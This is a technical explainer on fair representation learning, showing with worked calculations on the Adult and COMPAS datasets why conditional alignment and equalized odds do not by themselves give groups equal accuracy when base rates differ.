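# Fair representation learning and equal accuracy: whether aligning conditional distributions makes a model equally accurate for different groups

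## Equal accuracy, and what it means to align a representation

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that recodes data about people to carry little or no information about a chosen characteristic, such as sex or race. Other models then use the recoded data instead of the original records. The approach arose because models that learn from historical records tend to reproduce the differences in treatment those records contain, and deleting the column for sex or race seldom helps, since other columns correlate with it. Researchers judge the result by comparing a model's behaviour across groups, where a group is everyone who shares one value of the characteristic. One natural comparison is accuracy, which is equal when the model is right equally often for each group.

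The much-used *Adult* dataset (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1996) holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from 14 features, such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) trained an ordinary neural network on 30,162 of these records, with no correction for fairness, and tested it on another 15,060. The network got 15.7% of the test cases wrong. Its error rates for men and women summed to 0.275 and differed by 0.115, so it was wrong for 19.5% of men and 8.0% of women.

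The model was more accurate for women, for whom the outcome was easier to predict. Only 11.3% of the women in the data earned more than $50,000, against 31.0% of the men, so a model that answered "no" for everyone would be right for 88.7% of the women and 69.0% of the men. A gap in accuracy can therefore arise because the outcome is harder to predict for one group, without any special defect in how the model treats that group. Whether that makes the gap acceptable depends on what the predictions are for.

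### From input to representation to prediction

In a model like this one, an encoder g turns the input X (a person's features) into a representation Z, typically a list of numbers, and a predictor h turns Z into a prediction Ŷ of the true label Y. In Zhao and Gordon's network, Z is the output of the last hidden layer, a list of 100 numbers, and h is a logistic regression on Z. The predictor's only input is Z, so it cannot use any information that the encoder has left out.

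The sensitive attribute, A, is the characteristic whose influence the designer wants to limit. In the Adult dataset it is usually sex. Removing the sex column from X would achieve little, because the family relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife". The encoder has to remove information about A from all the features at once while keeping what is useful for prediction.

Building fairness into Z, instead of correcting the final predictions, lets one party enforce fairness while another builds the classifier. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) started this line of work with *Learning Fair Representations*. In their setup, an impartial party builds the encoder, and a vendor with access only to Z then builds whatever classifier suits its own objectives. Their encoder assigned each person probabilistically to a small set of prototypes, and training pushed each prototype to draw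 the same share of each group. They described such a representation as "composable and not ad hoc", meaning that any classification algorithm could run on top of it, and they hoped to reuse it for other classification tasks.

*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) gives a corporate version. A company's engineering, sales and marketing teams all want to train models on sensitive user data. If every team used the raw data, the leadership would have to audit every model. Instead, one trusted team produces Z, and the leadership checks Z once. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise makes the data producer responsible for fairness, so that the data's consumers don't have to think about it.

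Researchers are still trying to build fair representations that can be reused across tasks. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model whose representations gave competitive trade-offs between fairness and accuracy for three kinds of classifier, without fitting a new encoder for each task. But Pouget and colleagues complain that most papers test a representation only on the task that guided its training. When they tried prominent methods on other tasks, performance consistently fell where the new task had little to do with the old one, and some supposedly fair representations led to more unfairness than a classifier trained with no fairness measures.

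### Counting errors by group

The fairness measures below are all simple functions of counts. Suppose a bank predicts whether loan applicants will repay. "Positive" means that the applicant repays, and the bank lends to everyone it predicts to be positive. There are two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (truly positive) | 50 | 30 |
| – of whom the model predicts default (false negatives) | 5 | 12 |
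| Would default (truly negative) | 50 | 70 |
| – of whom the model predicts repayment (false positives) | 14 | 7 |
| All positive predictions | 59 | 25 |
| All errors | 19 | 19 |

A group's **base rate** is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Here it is 0.50 for group 0 and 0.30 for group 1. The absolute difference, 0.20, is the **base-rate gap**. The gap depends on the population and the choice of label, so changing the model does not affect it.

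The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the model predicts positive. It is 14 out of 50, or 28%, in group 0 and 7 out of 70, or 10%, in group 1. The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of actual positives that the model predicts negative. It is 10% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. Because each rate is calculated within a single class, neither depends directly on how common positives are in the group.

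Three criteria of fairness build on these quantities.

- **Demographic parity** requires equal rates of positive predictions in the groups. Here the rates are 59% and 25%, a gap of 0.34. Some papers call the criterion statistical parity or independence.
- **Equalized odds** requires equal FPR and equal FNR. The groups differ by 0.18 in FPR and by 0.30 in FNR; the **equalized-odds gap** is the larger of these differences, 0.30. Other names are separation and positive rate parity. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal FNR.
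- **Accuracy parity** requires equal overall error, and the **accuracy gap** is the absolute difference between the groups' errors. Both groups have an error of 19%, so the gap is zero.

The bank's model thus satisfies accuracy parity exactly. It makes 19 errors in each group, but 14 of those in group 0 are loans to people who will default, while 12 of those in group 1 are refusals to people who would have repaid. An applicant in group 1 who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as one in group 0, a difference that overall accuracy does not show.

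A model that never errs has an FPR and FNR of zero in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds and accuracy parity regardless of the base rates. It violates demographic parity if the base rates differ, because it predicts positives in each group at that group's base rate.

The arithmetic behind a group's overall error is a weighted average:

error = base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

For group 0 this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.19, and for group 1 it gives 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.19. Equalized odds constrains the two rates in this formula but does not change the weights, which come from the base rates.

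When the model predicts a number, such as a patient's healthcare spending, there are no false positives or false negatives. Accuracy parity then means that the groups have equal mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and truth.

### Adult and COMPAS

A well-known real case resembles the invented bank. COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by the company Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with new arrests over the following two years, counting any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The FPR was 44.85% for black defendants and 23.45% for white defendants. The FNR ran the other way, at 27.99% for black and 47.72% for white defendants.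 Yet the published counts put overall accuracy at 63.8% for black and 67.0% for white defendants, a difference of about three percentage points. (ProPublica's own text gives 63 and 59 percent, but those figures are the shares of defendants with higher-risk scores who did go on to reoffend, which is a different quantity.)

ProPublica's records have since become a standard dataset, also known as COMPAS. Researchers use it to train models of their own, which predict a new arrest within two years from features such as age and number of prior crimes. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, worked with both Adult and COMPAS and reported these base rates:

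| Dataset | Positive label | Group 0 | Group 1 | Base-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Men: 0.310 | Women: 0.113 | 0.196 |
| COMPAS | Reoffends within two years | White: 0.400 | Black: 0.529 | 0.129 |

Men make up 67.3% of the Adult dataset, as Zhao and colleagues state in their text, but their table gives that figure for women. The text is correct, because the overall base rate of 0.246 follows from 0.673 × 0.310 + 0.327 × 0.113, and swapping the shares would give about 0.177. In COMPAS, black defendants are 51.4% of the 6,172 people. That share matches a ProPublica sample of the same size with 3,175 black defendants and only 2,103 white ones, so the group that Zhao and colleagues label "white" seems to include Hispanic, Asian and other defendants.

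The COMPAS group base rates in the table are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a data-processing error that inflates the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% in a corrected sample. The error has little effect on the FPR, the FNR or overall accuracy, but it is safer to read the base rates as properties of a benchmark than as facts about defendants in Florida.

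### Marginal and conditional alignment

Aligning a representation means making its distribution the same in different groups. Much of the theory uses the **total variation distance** to measure how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose an encoder gives each person one of three codes, and the codes occur in proportions 50%, 30% and 20% in one group and 20%, 40% and 40% in the other. The groups differ most on the event "receives the first code", which has probability 0.50 in one group and 0.20 in the other, so the distance is 0.30. For a variable with only two values, such as the label Y, the total variation distance between two groups is the base-rate gap.

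**Marginal alignment** means that Z has the same distribution in every group:

P(Z | A = 0) = P(Z | A = 1)

**Conditional alignment** means that Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label:

P(Z | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Suppose the bank's encoder reduces each applicant to a code of "strong" or "weak". The representation has marginal alignment if 40% of each group receive "strong", regardless of which applicants they are. It has conditional alignment if, in both groups, "strong" goes to 80% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default. In that case, group 0 has 40 + 5 = 45 strong codes and group 1 has 24 + 7 = 31. The overall distributions differ only because group 0 contains more people who would repay.

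Each kind of alignment carries over to the predictions. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, set out both implications side by side, and the proofs are short. Let S be the set of representations for which the predictor h gives a positive answer. Then marginal alignment implies demographic parity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Z in S | A = 0) = P(Z in S | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

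Conditional alignment implies equalized odds, by the same steps among people with true label y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z in S | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z in S | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

With y = 0, the last line equates the groups' false positive rates. With y = 1, it equates their true positive rates, and therefore their false negative rates. The argument assumes only that h takes Z as its sole input, so whoever builds the encoder can guarantee that these rates will be equal across groups for any predictor later built on Z. The guarantee fails if a later user also gives the predictor the sensitive attribute or sets a different cut-off for each group.

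In practice alignment is never exact, but the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z limits the gaps that can result. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, including the event "Z falls in S". So if the distributions are at most 0.05 apart, no predictor built on Z can have a demographic parity gap above 0.05. Likewise, if they are at most 0.05 apart among people whose true label is negative and among people whose true label is positive, the equalized-odds gap cannot exceed 0.05.

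Marginal alignment does not depend on Y, so it guarantees demographic parity for whatever a later user predicts from Z. Conditional alignment guarantees equalized odds only for the label used in the alignment. If a representation is aligned on loan repayment, predictions of repayment will satisfy equalized odds, but predictions of who will move house, made from the same Z, may not. However, whenever base rates differ, marginal alignment sets a lower bound on the groups' combined error.

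### The question

Neither implication is about accuracy parity. Conditional alignment gives groups equal error rates at each true label, but a group's overall error also depends on its mix of labels.

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a method for yes-or-no predictions can "simultaneously guarantee equalized odds and accuracy parity," which they described as an open question. Researchers already knew that equalized odds conflicts with demographic parity unless the label is independent of group membership, and that demographic parity can lead to accuracy parity under some conditions. Zhao and colleagues found that a method can guarantee both by changing the training loss as well as aligning the conditional distributions.

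Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, studied whether aligning conditional distributions makes numerical predictions equally accurate across groups. They wrote that it had been unclear whether aligning them through adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to defeat a second model that guesses the group, could lead to accuracy parity even approximately. They gave an upper bound on the accuracy gap and ran experiments on five datasets. Exact equality between two groups is hard to achieve on real data, so the practical issue is how small the gap becomes and what determines its size.

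## Calculating how much of the accuracy gap alignment can remove

Before training a model, a designer can estimate how large an accuracy gap conditional alignment will leave, using only the groups' base rates and a guess at the trained model's error rates.

### When the alignment is exact

Rearranging the weighted average for a group's error gives

error = FPR + base rate × (FNR − FPR)

For fixed FPR and FNR, this is a straight line. A group with no true positives would have an error equal to the FPR, a group with nothing but true positives would have an error equal to the FNR, and real groups fall in between. Exact conditional alignment puts both groups on the same line. Their errors then differ only because their base rates differ:

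accuracy gap = base-rate gap × |FNR − FPR|

Zhao and colleagues derive this identity for any classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Naidu (2026) arrives at the same identity in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* while studying how an outsider could infer the make-up of a model's training data, for instance by comparing the model's accuracy on different groups. Naidu calls the remaining gap the "base-rate floor" because it persists under perfect equalized odds.

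Suppose an aligned model for the Adult dataset has an FPR of 0.06 and an FNR of 0.45 for both men and women. A model trained simply to make few errors on this data tends to have a high FNR and a low FPR, because three-quarters of the labels are negative. The groups' errors are

men: 0.310 × 0.45 + 0.690 × 0.06 = 0.181

women: 0.113 × 0.45 + 0.887 × 0.06 = 0.104

The accuracy gap is 0.077, two-thirds of the 0.115 gap in Zhao and Gordon's uncorrected network. The model misses nearly half of the high earners of each sex, and high earners are almost three times as common among men, so the model is less accurate for men.

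If the aligned model instead has an FPR and an FNR of 0.18, both groups have an error of 0.18 and the gap is zero. Men's error hardly changes, but women's rises from 0.104 to 0.18. Among 1,000 women, the first model makes about 53 false positives and 51 false negatives, while the second makes about 160 and 20. The zero gap does not show whether recognising about 30 more high earners justifies mistaking more than 100 additional low earners for high earners.

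The same calculation works for COMPAS, using the benchmark's base rates. If both groups had the error rates that ProPublica found for black defendants (FPR 0.449, FNR 0.280), the overall error would be 0.381 for white defendants and 0.359 for black defendants, a gap of 0.022. With the rates it found for white defendants (FPR 0.235, FNR 0.477), the errors would be 0.332 and 0.363, a gap of 0.031 in the opposite direction. The real tool's gap is about 0.03, with a higher error for black defendants, so equalized odds would do little to shrink it and could reverse its direction.

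### Which aligned models have equal accuracy

The identity expresses the accuracy gap as a product of two factors, so the gap is zero if either factor is zero. If the groups have equal base rates, alignment alone removes the gap, whatever the error rates. If the base rates differ, the model's FPR must also equal its FNR. The table gives the gap calculated from the identity for several models that satisfy equalized odds exactly, using Adult's base rates.

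| Model | FPR | FNR | Error, men | Error, women | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious about predicting high income | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.181 | 0.104 | 0.077 |
| Balanced | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Generous in predicting high income | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.043 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 1 | 0.310 | 0.113 | 0.197 |

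The generous model is less accurate for women, because most of its errors are false positives and a larger share of women have negative labels. The coin flip is equally accurate for both groups but useless as a predictor. An encoder that gives everyone the same Z is perfectly aligned, because Z cannot distinguish the groups, but a predictor that then always answers "no" has an accuracy gap equal to the whole base-rate gap. No aligned model can have a larger gap, because FPR and FNR cannot differ by more than 1.

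One of Naidu's experiments suggests how a model might move towards the bottom row. He trained a model to predict income from US census data on men only, then continued training on women, replaying some of the men's records and adding a penalty for violating equalized odds. The accuracy gap was 4.2 percentage points without the penalty, 2.5 points with a penalty weight of 1, and 10.8 points with a weight of 5. Naidu attributes the increase to the base-rate floor. The sweep alone does not establish this, but it is plausible, because a penalty that outweighs the prediction loss pushes the model towards nearly constant answers, which easily satisfy equalized odds.

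Naidu also says that a model is "no better than random" when the floor is zero, which happens when its true positive rate and FPR sum to 1. This is a mistake. The two rates sum to 1 whenever FPR equals FNR. That is true of the coin, but also of the balanced model in the table, which has a true positive rate of 0.82 and an FPR of 0.18. A model guesses at random when its true positive rate equals its FPR.

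Accuracy parity is a different criterion from demographic parity. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) splits the gap between groups' positive prediction rates into parts due to differences in true positive rates, false positive rates and base rates. Under equalized odds only the last part remains, and it equals the base-rate gap times the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A model with equalized odds and unequal base rates can therefore reach demographic parity only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it no better than guessing. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*.

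In an invented example, a bank preselects 30% of mortgage applicants in each of two age groups, and applicants who would repay are no more likely to be chosen than those who would not. The share who would repay is 33% in one group and 10% in the other. The procedure satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, but its error rate is 43% in the first group and 34% in the second. If accuracy parity were also required, the bank could only select applicants by flipping a fair coin. A useful model can satisfy equalized odds and accuracy parity if demographic parity is not required.

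### When the alignment is only approximate

Real training leaves some difference between the groups' error rates. To see what that does to accuracy, write p0 and p1 for the two base rates, and Err0 and Err1 for the groups' errors:

Err0 − Err1 = [(1 − p0) FPR0 + p0 FNR0] − [(1 − p1) FPR1 + p1 FNR1]

Now add and subtract the error that group 0 would have if it kept its own base rate but had group 1's error rates, which is (1 − p0) FPR1 + p0 FNR1. Collecting terms gives an exact split:

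Err0 − Err1 = [(1 − p0)(FPR0 − FPR1) + p0 (FNR0 − FNR1)] + (p0 − p1)(FNR1 − FPR1)

The bracket is the error-rate part, and perfect alignment makes it zero. The last term is the base-rate part, the accuracy gap that would exist if both groups had group 1's error rates.

The weights in the bracket, 1 − p0 and p0, add up to 1, so the bracket is an average of two differences and cannot be larger than the equalized-odds gap. It follows that

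accuracy gap ≤ equalized-odds gap + base-rate gap × |FNR1 − FPR1|

By the same reasoning, the accuracy gap is at least the second term minus the first. A small equalized-odds gap therefore keeps the accuracy gap close to the base-rate part, whether that part is small or large. The equalized-odds gap is at most the total variation distance between the aligned distributions, so a designer can use that distance instead. If the groups' distributions are at most 0.05 apart at each label and one group has the cautious model's rates, the accuracy gap on Adult is between 0.027 and 0.127.

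Conditional alignment can even create an accuracy gap. The invented bank from the previous section has no gap because its error-rate part, 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × (−0.30) = −0.06, cancels its base-rate part, 0.20 × 0.30 = +0.06. Alignment that gave group 0 the error rates of group 1 would remove the first part and leave the second, so group 0 would have 25 errors while group 1 would still have 19.

### The split in a trained model

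Published counts for Adult let us compute both parts for a real model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained one logistic regression normally and another against an adversary that saw the prediction and the true label. The second model learned to make predictions that gave the adversary no more information about a person's sex than the true label already did. This method acts on the predictions instead of a representation, but it also aims to equalize error rates.

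| | Ordinary model | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, men / women | 0.092 / 0.025 | 0.070 / 0.065 |
| FNR, men / women | 0.367 / 0.449 | 0.435 / 0.446 |
| Overall error, men / women | 0.174 / 0.071 | 0.179 / 0.106 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.103 | 0.073 |
| – error-rate part | 0.022 | less than 0.001 |
| – base-rate part | 0.081 | 0.073 |

The training nearly equalized FPR and FNR between men and women. The remaining differences are not statistically significant, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But 71% of the accuracy gap remained, and nearly all of that is the base-rate part, which further alignment could not remove. The gap shrank only because women's error rose by 3.5 percentage points while men's rose by half a point.

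### Choosing a reference group

The split above treats group 1's error rates as the reference. Using group 0's rates is just as legitimate, and gives another exact split:

Err0 − Err1 = [(1 − p1)(FPR0 − FPR1) + p1 (FNR0 − FNR1)] + (p0 − p1)(FNR0 − FPR0)

The total is the same but the parts differ. For the invented bank, the error-rate part changes from −0.06 to +0.036 and the base-rate part from +0.06 to −0.036.

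Economists call this difficulty the index number problem. It arises in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard way to divide a gap between groups, such as a pay gap, into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for people with the same characteristics. The accuracy split has the same form, with the true label as the only characteristic. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested how often the choice of reference changes the conclusion. They compared the hospital mortality of men and women in 139 subsets of an intensive care dataset. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. With a large pretrained model, at least one part changed sign in 76 subsets, and the reversal was significant in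 19. They recommend always reporting both directions rather than averaging them, because an average of parts with opposite signs hides the disagreement.

Alignment makes the choice of reference group matter less. The two versions of the base-rate part differ by at most twice the base-rate gap times the equalized-odds gap, so they agree when equalized odds holds. For Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model, the base-rate part is 0.081 with women's rates as the reference and 0.053 with men's. For their model with the adversary, it is 0.073 with women's rates and 0.070 with men's.

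Before any fair training, a designer can therefore roughly forecast the gap that alignment will leave by taking an ordinary model's errors by group and computing the base-rate part in both directions. Here the forecast was 0.053 to 0.081, and the gap after alignment was 0.073. The gap could still fall outside the forecast range, because training may settle on a common pair of error rates that neither group had at the start.

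### The bound of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound for classifiers that satisfy equalized odds only approximately. Their Theorem 3.3 holds for any classifier:

accuracy gap ≤ base-rate gap × (FPR + FNR) + 2 × equalized-odds gap

Here FPR and FNR are the rates for both groups pooled. The paper calls the sum of the two rates the balanced error rate, although many writers use that name for half the sum.

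The bound is correct but looser than the one that follows from the exact split, for two reasons. First, the proof adds the sizes of the groups' difference in false positives and their difference in false negatives. If the groups have the same error rates, these differences have opposite signs, because the group with the larger share of actual positives has more false negatives and fewer false positives. They therefore partly cancel in the accuracy gap, but not when their sizes are added, so the bound has FPR + FNR where the identity has |FNR − FPR|. Second, the proof rounds several weights up to 1, which doubles the term for the equalized-odds gap.

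For Zhang and colleagues' model with the adversary, Theorem 3.3 bounds the accuracy gap at 0.118, and the exact split gives a bound of 0.084. The true gap is 0.073. For their ordinary model, the two bounds are 0.250 and 0.163, and the true gap is 0.103.

Under equalized odds, the exact quantity to minimise for accuracy parity is the difference between FPR and FNR. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it suffices to minimise the sum of the two rates, which measures how useful the model is. If the sum reaches zero, the model is perfect and the accuracy gap is zero. Otherwise, reducing the sum lowers the bound on the gap but doesn't necessarily lower the gap itself. On Adult's base rates, for example, an aligned model with both rates at 0.18 has a sum of 0.36 and no accuracy gap, while one with an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20 has a smaller sum, 0.30, but a gap of 0.020. Zhao and colleagues recognise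 that their bound may not be the tightest, and they point out that FPR and FNR only need to equal each other, which is a much weaker requirement than a sum of zero.

### More than two labels

The same arithmetic applies when there are more than two labels. Under exact alignment, the difference between two groups' error rates is a sum over all labels, where each term is the difference in the label's share between the groups times the error rate at that label. The sum is zero if the error rate is the same at every label, which generalizes the condition FPR = FNR.

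Suppose three labels make up 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 20%, 30% and 50% of the other. Suppose also that an aligned model's error rates at these labels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in both groups. The groups' overall error rates are then 0.17 and 0.23. If the error rate were 0.2 at every label, both would be 0.20.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) proves a bound of this kind for a model that learns from one population and is used on another. The two populations correspond to the groups here. With exact alignment, the bound on the gap is the sum of the absolute differences in label shares times the highest error rate at any label. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, three times the true gap of 0.06. Like Theorem 3.3, the bound depends on how large the error rates are, although they affect the gap only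 through how much they differ across labels.

### When base rates change

Base rates in each group may change after a model is trained. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) analyse this case in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume that the distribution of features among people with a given label in a given group stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while patients who have it keep showing the same symptoms. A fixed model's FPR and FNR in each group then do not change, so a model that satisfied equalized odds at the start still does.

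The accuracy gap does change, because each group's error depends linearly on its base rate. The cautious model for Adult has an FPR of 0.06 and an FNR of 0.45. If women's base rate rose from 0.113 to 0.25 and men's stayed the same, the accuracy gap would shrink from 0.077 to 0.023. If women's base rate fell to 0.05 instead, the gap would grow to 0.101. If both base rates rose by the same amount, the gap would not change. The balanced model's error stays at 0.18 for both groups in all these cases, because it does not depend on the base rate.

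Accuracy parity that depends on cancellation is more fragile. At the invented bank, group 0's error falls as the repayment rate rises, while group 1's error increases, and the two happen to be equal at the current base rates. If the repayment rate fell by ten percentage points in both groups, group 0's error would rise to 20.8% and group 1's would fall to 16%.

Asiaee and Aryan also show how to estimate a model's new error without new labels. Each group's FPR and FNR come from the old labelled data, and the new base rates are estimated from unlabelled new data. One simple way to estimate a base rate is from the share of positive predictions. If the cautious model now predicts a high income for 17% of women, their base rate must be (0.17 − 0.06) / (0.55 − 0.06), or about 0.22, where 0.55 is the true positive rate. Women's error is then about 0.148, and the accuracy gap is about 0.033 if men's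 base rate has not changed.

In tests on synthetic data, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 no matter how far the base rates shifted, while the gap in positive predictions grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. The researchers built these shifts to satisfy their assumption, so the tests confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how often the assumption holds in practice.

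There is good reason to expect exceptions. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, an article in the BMJ, models a medical test in populations where a disease is more or less common because they differ in the average of an underlying variable. As the disease becomes rarer, the test's FPR falls and its FNR rises, and the rates vary by as much as 30%. The ordinary Adult model also has a lower FPR and a higher FNR for women, whose base rate is lower than men's.

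Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, study settings where the distribution of features changes but the probability of a positive label given those features does not. They can prove only upper and lower bounds on each group's true positive rate, so equalized odds may fail even though the model has not changed.

Income prediction probably resembles this second case more than the disease example, since education and working hours help determine income. If women's base rate rises because more women work full time, the hours of the women who remain low earners are likely to change too. The FPR and FNR measured at training time would then be out of date, and the designer would need newly labelled data to find the accuracy gap.

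## Choosing which distributions to align

Marginal alignment is more convenient than conditional alignment because it needs no true labels and the same representation can be used for any later task. But when base rates differ between groups, marginal alignment forces errors that conditional alignment does not, and neither makes the model equally accurate for each group.

### The errors that marginal alignment forces

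Zhao and Gordon proved that the errors of any yes-or-no predictor with demographic parity satisfy

Err0 + Err1 ≥ base-rate gap

The proof needs little more than counting. Write p0 and p1 for the base rates and q0 and q1 for the groups' shares of positive predictions. Each wrong prediction moves a group's share of positive predictions by one person, so this share can't differ from the base rate by more than the error rate:

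|p0 − q0| ≤ Err0 and |p1 − q1| ≤ Err1

The distance from p0 to p1 can't be longer than a route that goes through q0 and q1, so

|p0 − p1| ≤ Err0 + |q0 − q1| + Err1

Demographic parity means q0 equals q1, which removes the middle term. Marginal alignment implies demographic parity, so the result holds for every predictor built on a marginally aligned representation, no matter how much data or computing power went into it.

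At least one group must therefore have an error of at least half the base-rate gap. On Adult, where the gap is 0.197, the model must be wrong for at least 9.8% of men or at least 9.8% of women. The theorem weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes. This matters when one group is small, because a model can then have a low overall error but a high error on the minority.

The invented bank shows how the errors can be divided between groups. Of 100 applicants in each group, 50 would repay in group 0 and 30 in group 1. Suppose an encoder ranks everyone who would repay above everyone who would default within each group, and Z is the applicant's percentile in their own group. Z then has the same distribution in both groups. If the bank lends to the top 40% of each group, it refuses 10 people in group 0 who would have repaid and lends to 10 people in group 1 who would default. The error rate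 is 0.10 in each group, and the sum equals the base-rate gap of 0.20, which is the smallest sum possible under demographic parity. If the bank lends to the top 30% instead, it makes 20 errors in group 0 and none in group 1, and the sum of the error rates is still 0.20.

Marginal alignment allows equal accuracy but doesn't produce it. The cut-off determines how the unavoidable errors are divided between the groups. Even when they are divided equally, one group's errors are all wrongful refusals and the other's are all bad loans.

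For approximate alignment, the middle term stays in the inequality:

Err0 + Err1 ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap

The demographic parity gap of any predictor based on Z is at most the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, so the groups' errors must also add up to at least the base-rate gap minus that distance. Zhao and Gordon give similar bounds for the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances. When the alignment is exact, the total variation bound is the strongest of the three.

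A designer can estimate the distance by trying to guess people's group from Z. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) proved in *Provably Fair Representations* that the demographic parity gap of any decision built on a representation is at most 1 − 2b, where b is the best possible guesser's error rate, averaged over the two groups. If that error rate is 45%, no decision can have a demographic parity gap above 0.10, and on Adult a model's error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.097. A weak guesser makes b look larger than it is, so the estimated limit on the gap can be too low.

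### When marginal alignment would give equal accuracy

Zhao and Gordon also proved a positive result about the accuracy gap. It uses each group's optimal rule, the rule that makes the fewest errors for that group from the predictor's input. A group's noise is the error that remains even under its optimal rule, because people with identical inputs can have different labels. For any yes-or-no predictor,

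accuracy gap ≤ noise in group 0 + noise in group 1 + distance + disagreement

The distance is the total variation distance between the groups' input distributions. The disagreement is the share of people for whom the two optimal rules give different answers, measured in the group where that share is smaller.

Zhao and Gordon prove this by changing one thing at a time. A predictor's error in a group differs from the rate at which it contradicts that group's optimal rule by at most the noise. They then compare how often the predictor contradicts rule 0 in group 0 with how often it contradicts rule 1 in group 1. Replacing rule 0 with rule 1 within group 0 changes the rate by at most the disagreement. Moving from group 0 to group 1 then changes it by at most the distance.

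If there is no noise and both groups have the same optimal rule, only the distance between the marginal distributions is left, so marginal alignment guarantees accuracy parity. Zhao and Gordon present this as a sufficient condition, but it is very restrictive because the assumptions together imply equal base rates. Without noise, every label matches the shared rule's output, and that rule gives the same share of positives in two groups whose inputs have the same distribution.

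The problem remains when the assumptions hold only roughly, because the right-hand side of the theorem is always at least as large as the base-rate gap. This follows from an argument similar to the one for the lower bound. Group 0's base rate differs from the share of positive answers under its own optimal rule by at most group 0's noise. Switching to group 1's optimal rule changes that share by at most the disagreement, and then switching to group 1 changes it by at most the distance. The resulting share differs from group 1's base rate by at most group 1's noise. On Adult, the theorem can therefore never guarantee an accuracy gap below 0.197, although Zhao and Gordon's uncorrected network already has a gap of 0.115.

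Chi and colleagues raised a related objection. The noise and the optimal rules depend on the predictor's input. When that input is Z, they depend on the encoder, so training the encoder to shrink the distance can increase the other terms. Chi and colleagues add that the optimal rules are unknown and intractable to approximate, so a designer can't easily check whether this has happened.

Simple encoders can produce both effects. An encoder that gives everyone the same Z reduces the distance to zero, but on Adult the best rule is then "no" for both sexes, and the noise adds up to 0.310 + 0.113 = 0.423. On the original inputs, the noise adds up to at most 0.275, the sum of the uncorrected network's errors, because the optimal rules can do no worse than the network. The bank's percentile encoder increases the disagreement instead. Suppose that one rule on the original features separated repayers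 from defaulters perfectly in both groups. The noise and the disagreement were then zero, and the distance was at least 0.20. After the encoding, the distance is zero, but the optimal rule is to lend to the top 50% in group 0 and the top 30% in group 1. These rules disagree about a fifth of the applicants, so alignment has only moved the 0.20 from the distance to the disagreement.

### Marginal alignment on the Adult dataset

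Zhao and Gordon tested marginal alignment by adding an adversary to their network, a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units that predicts a person's sex from the 100 numbers in Z. The training loss combines the error in predicting income with a term, scaled by the adversary's weight, that rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts sex poorly. They kept the learning rate, the number of training passes and everything else fixed. The table gives their results. The errors for men and women follow from the sum and difference they report, and the last column is the lower bound on the sum, 0.197 minus the demographic parity gap.

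| Adversary's weight | Demographic parity gap | Error, men | Error, women | Accuracy gap | Sum of errors | Lower bound on sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.195 | 0.080 | 0.115 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
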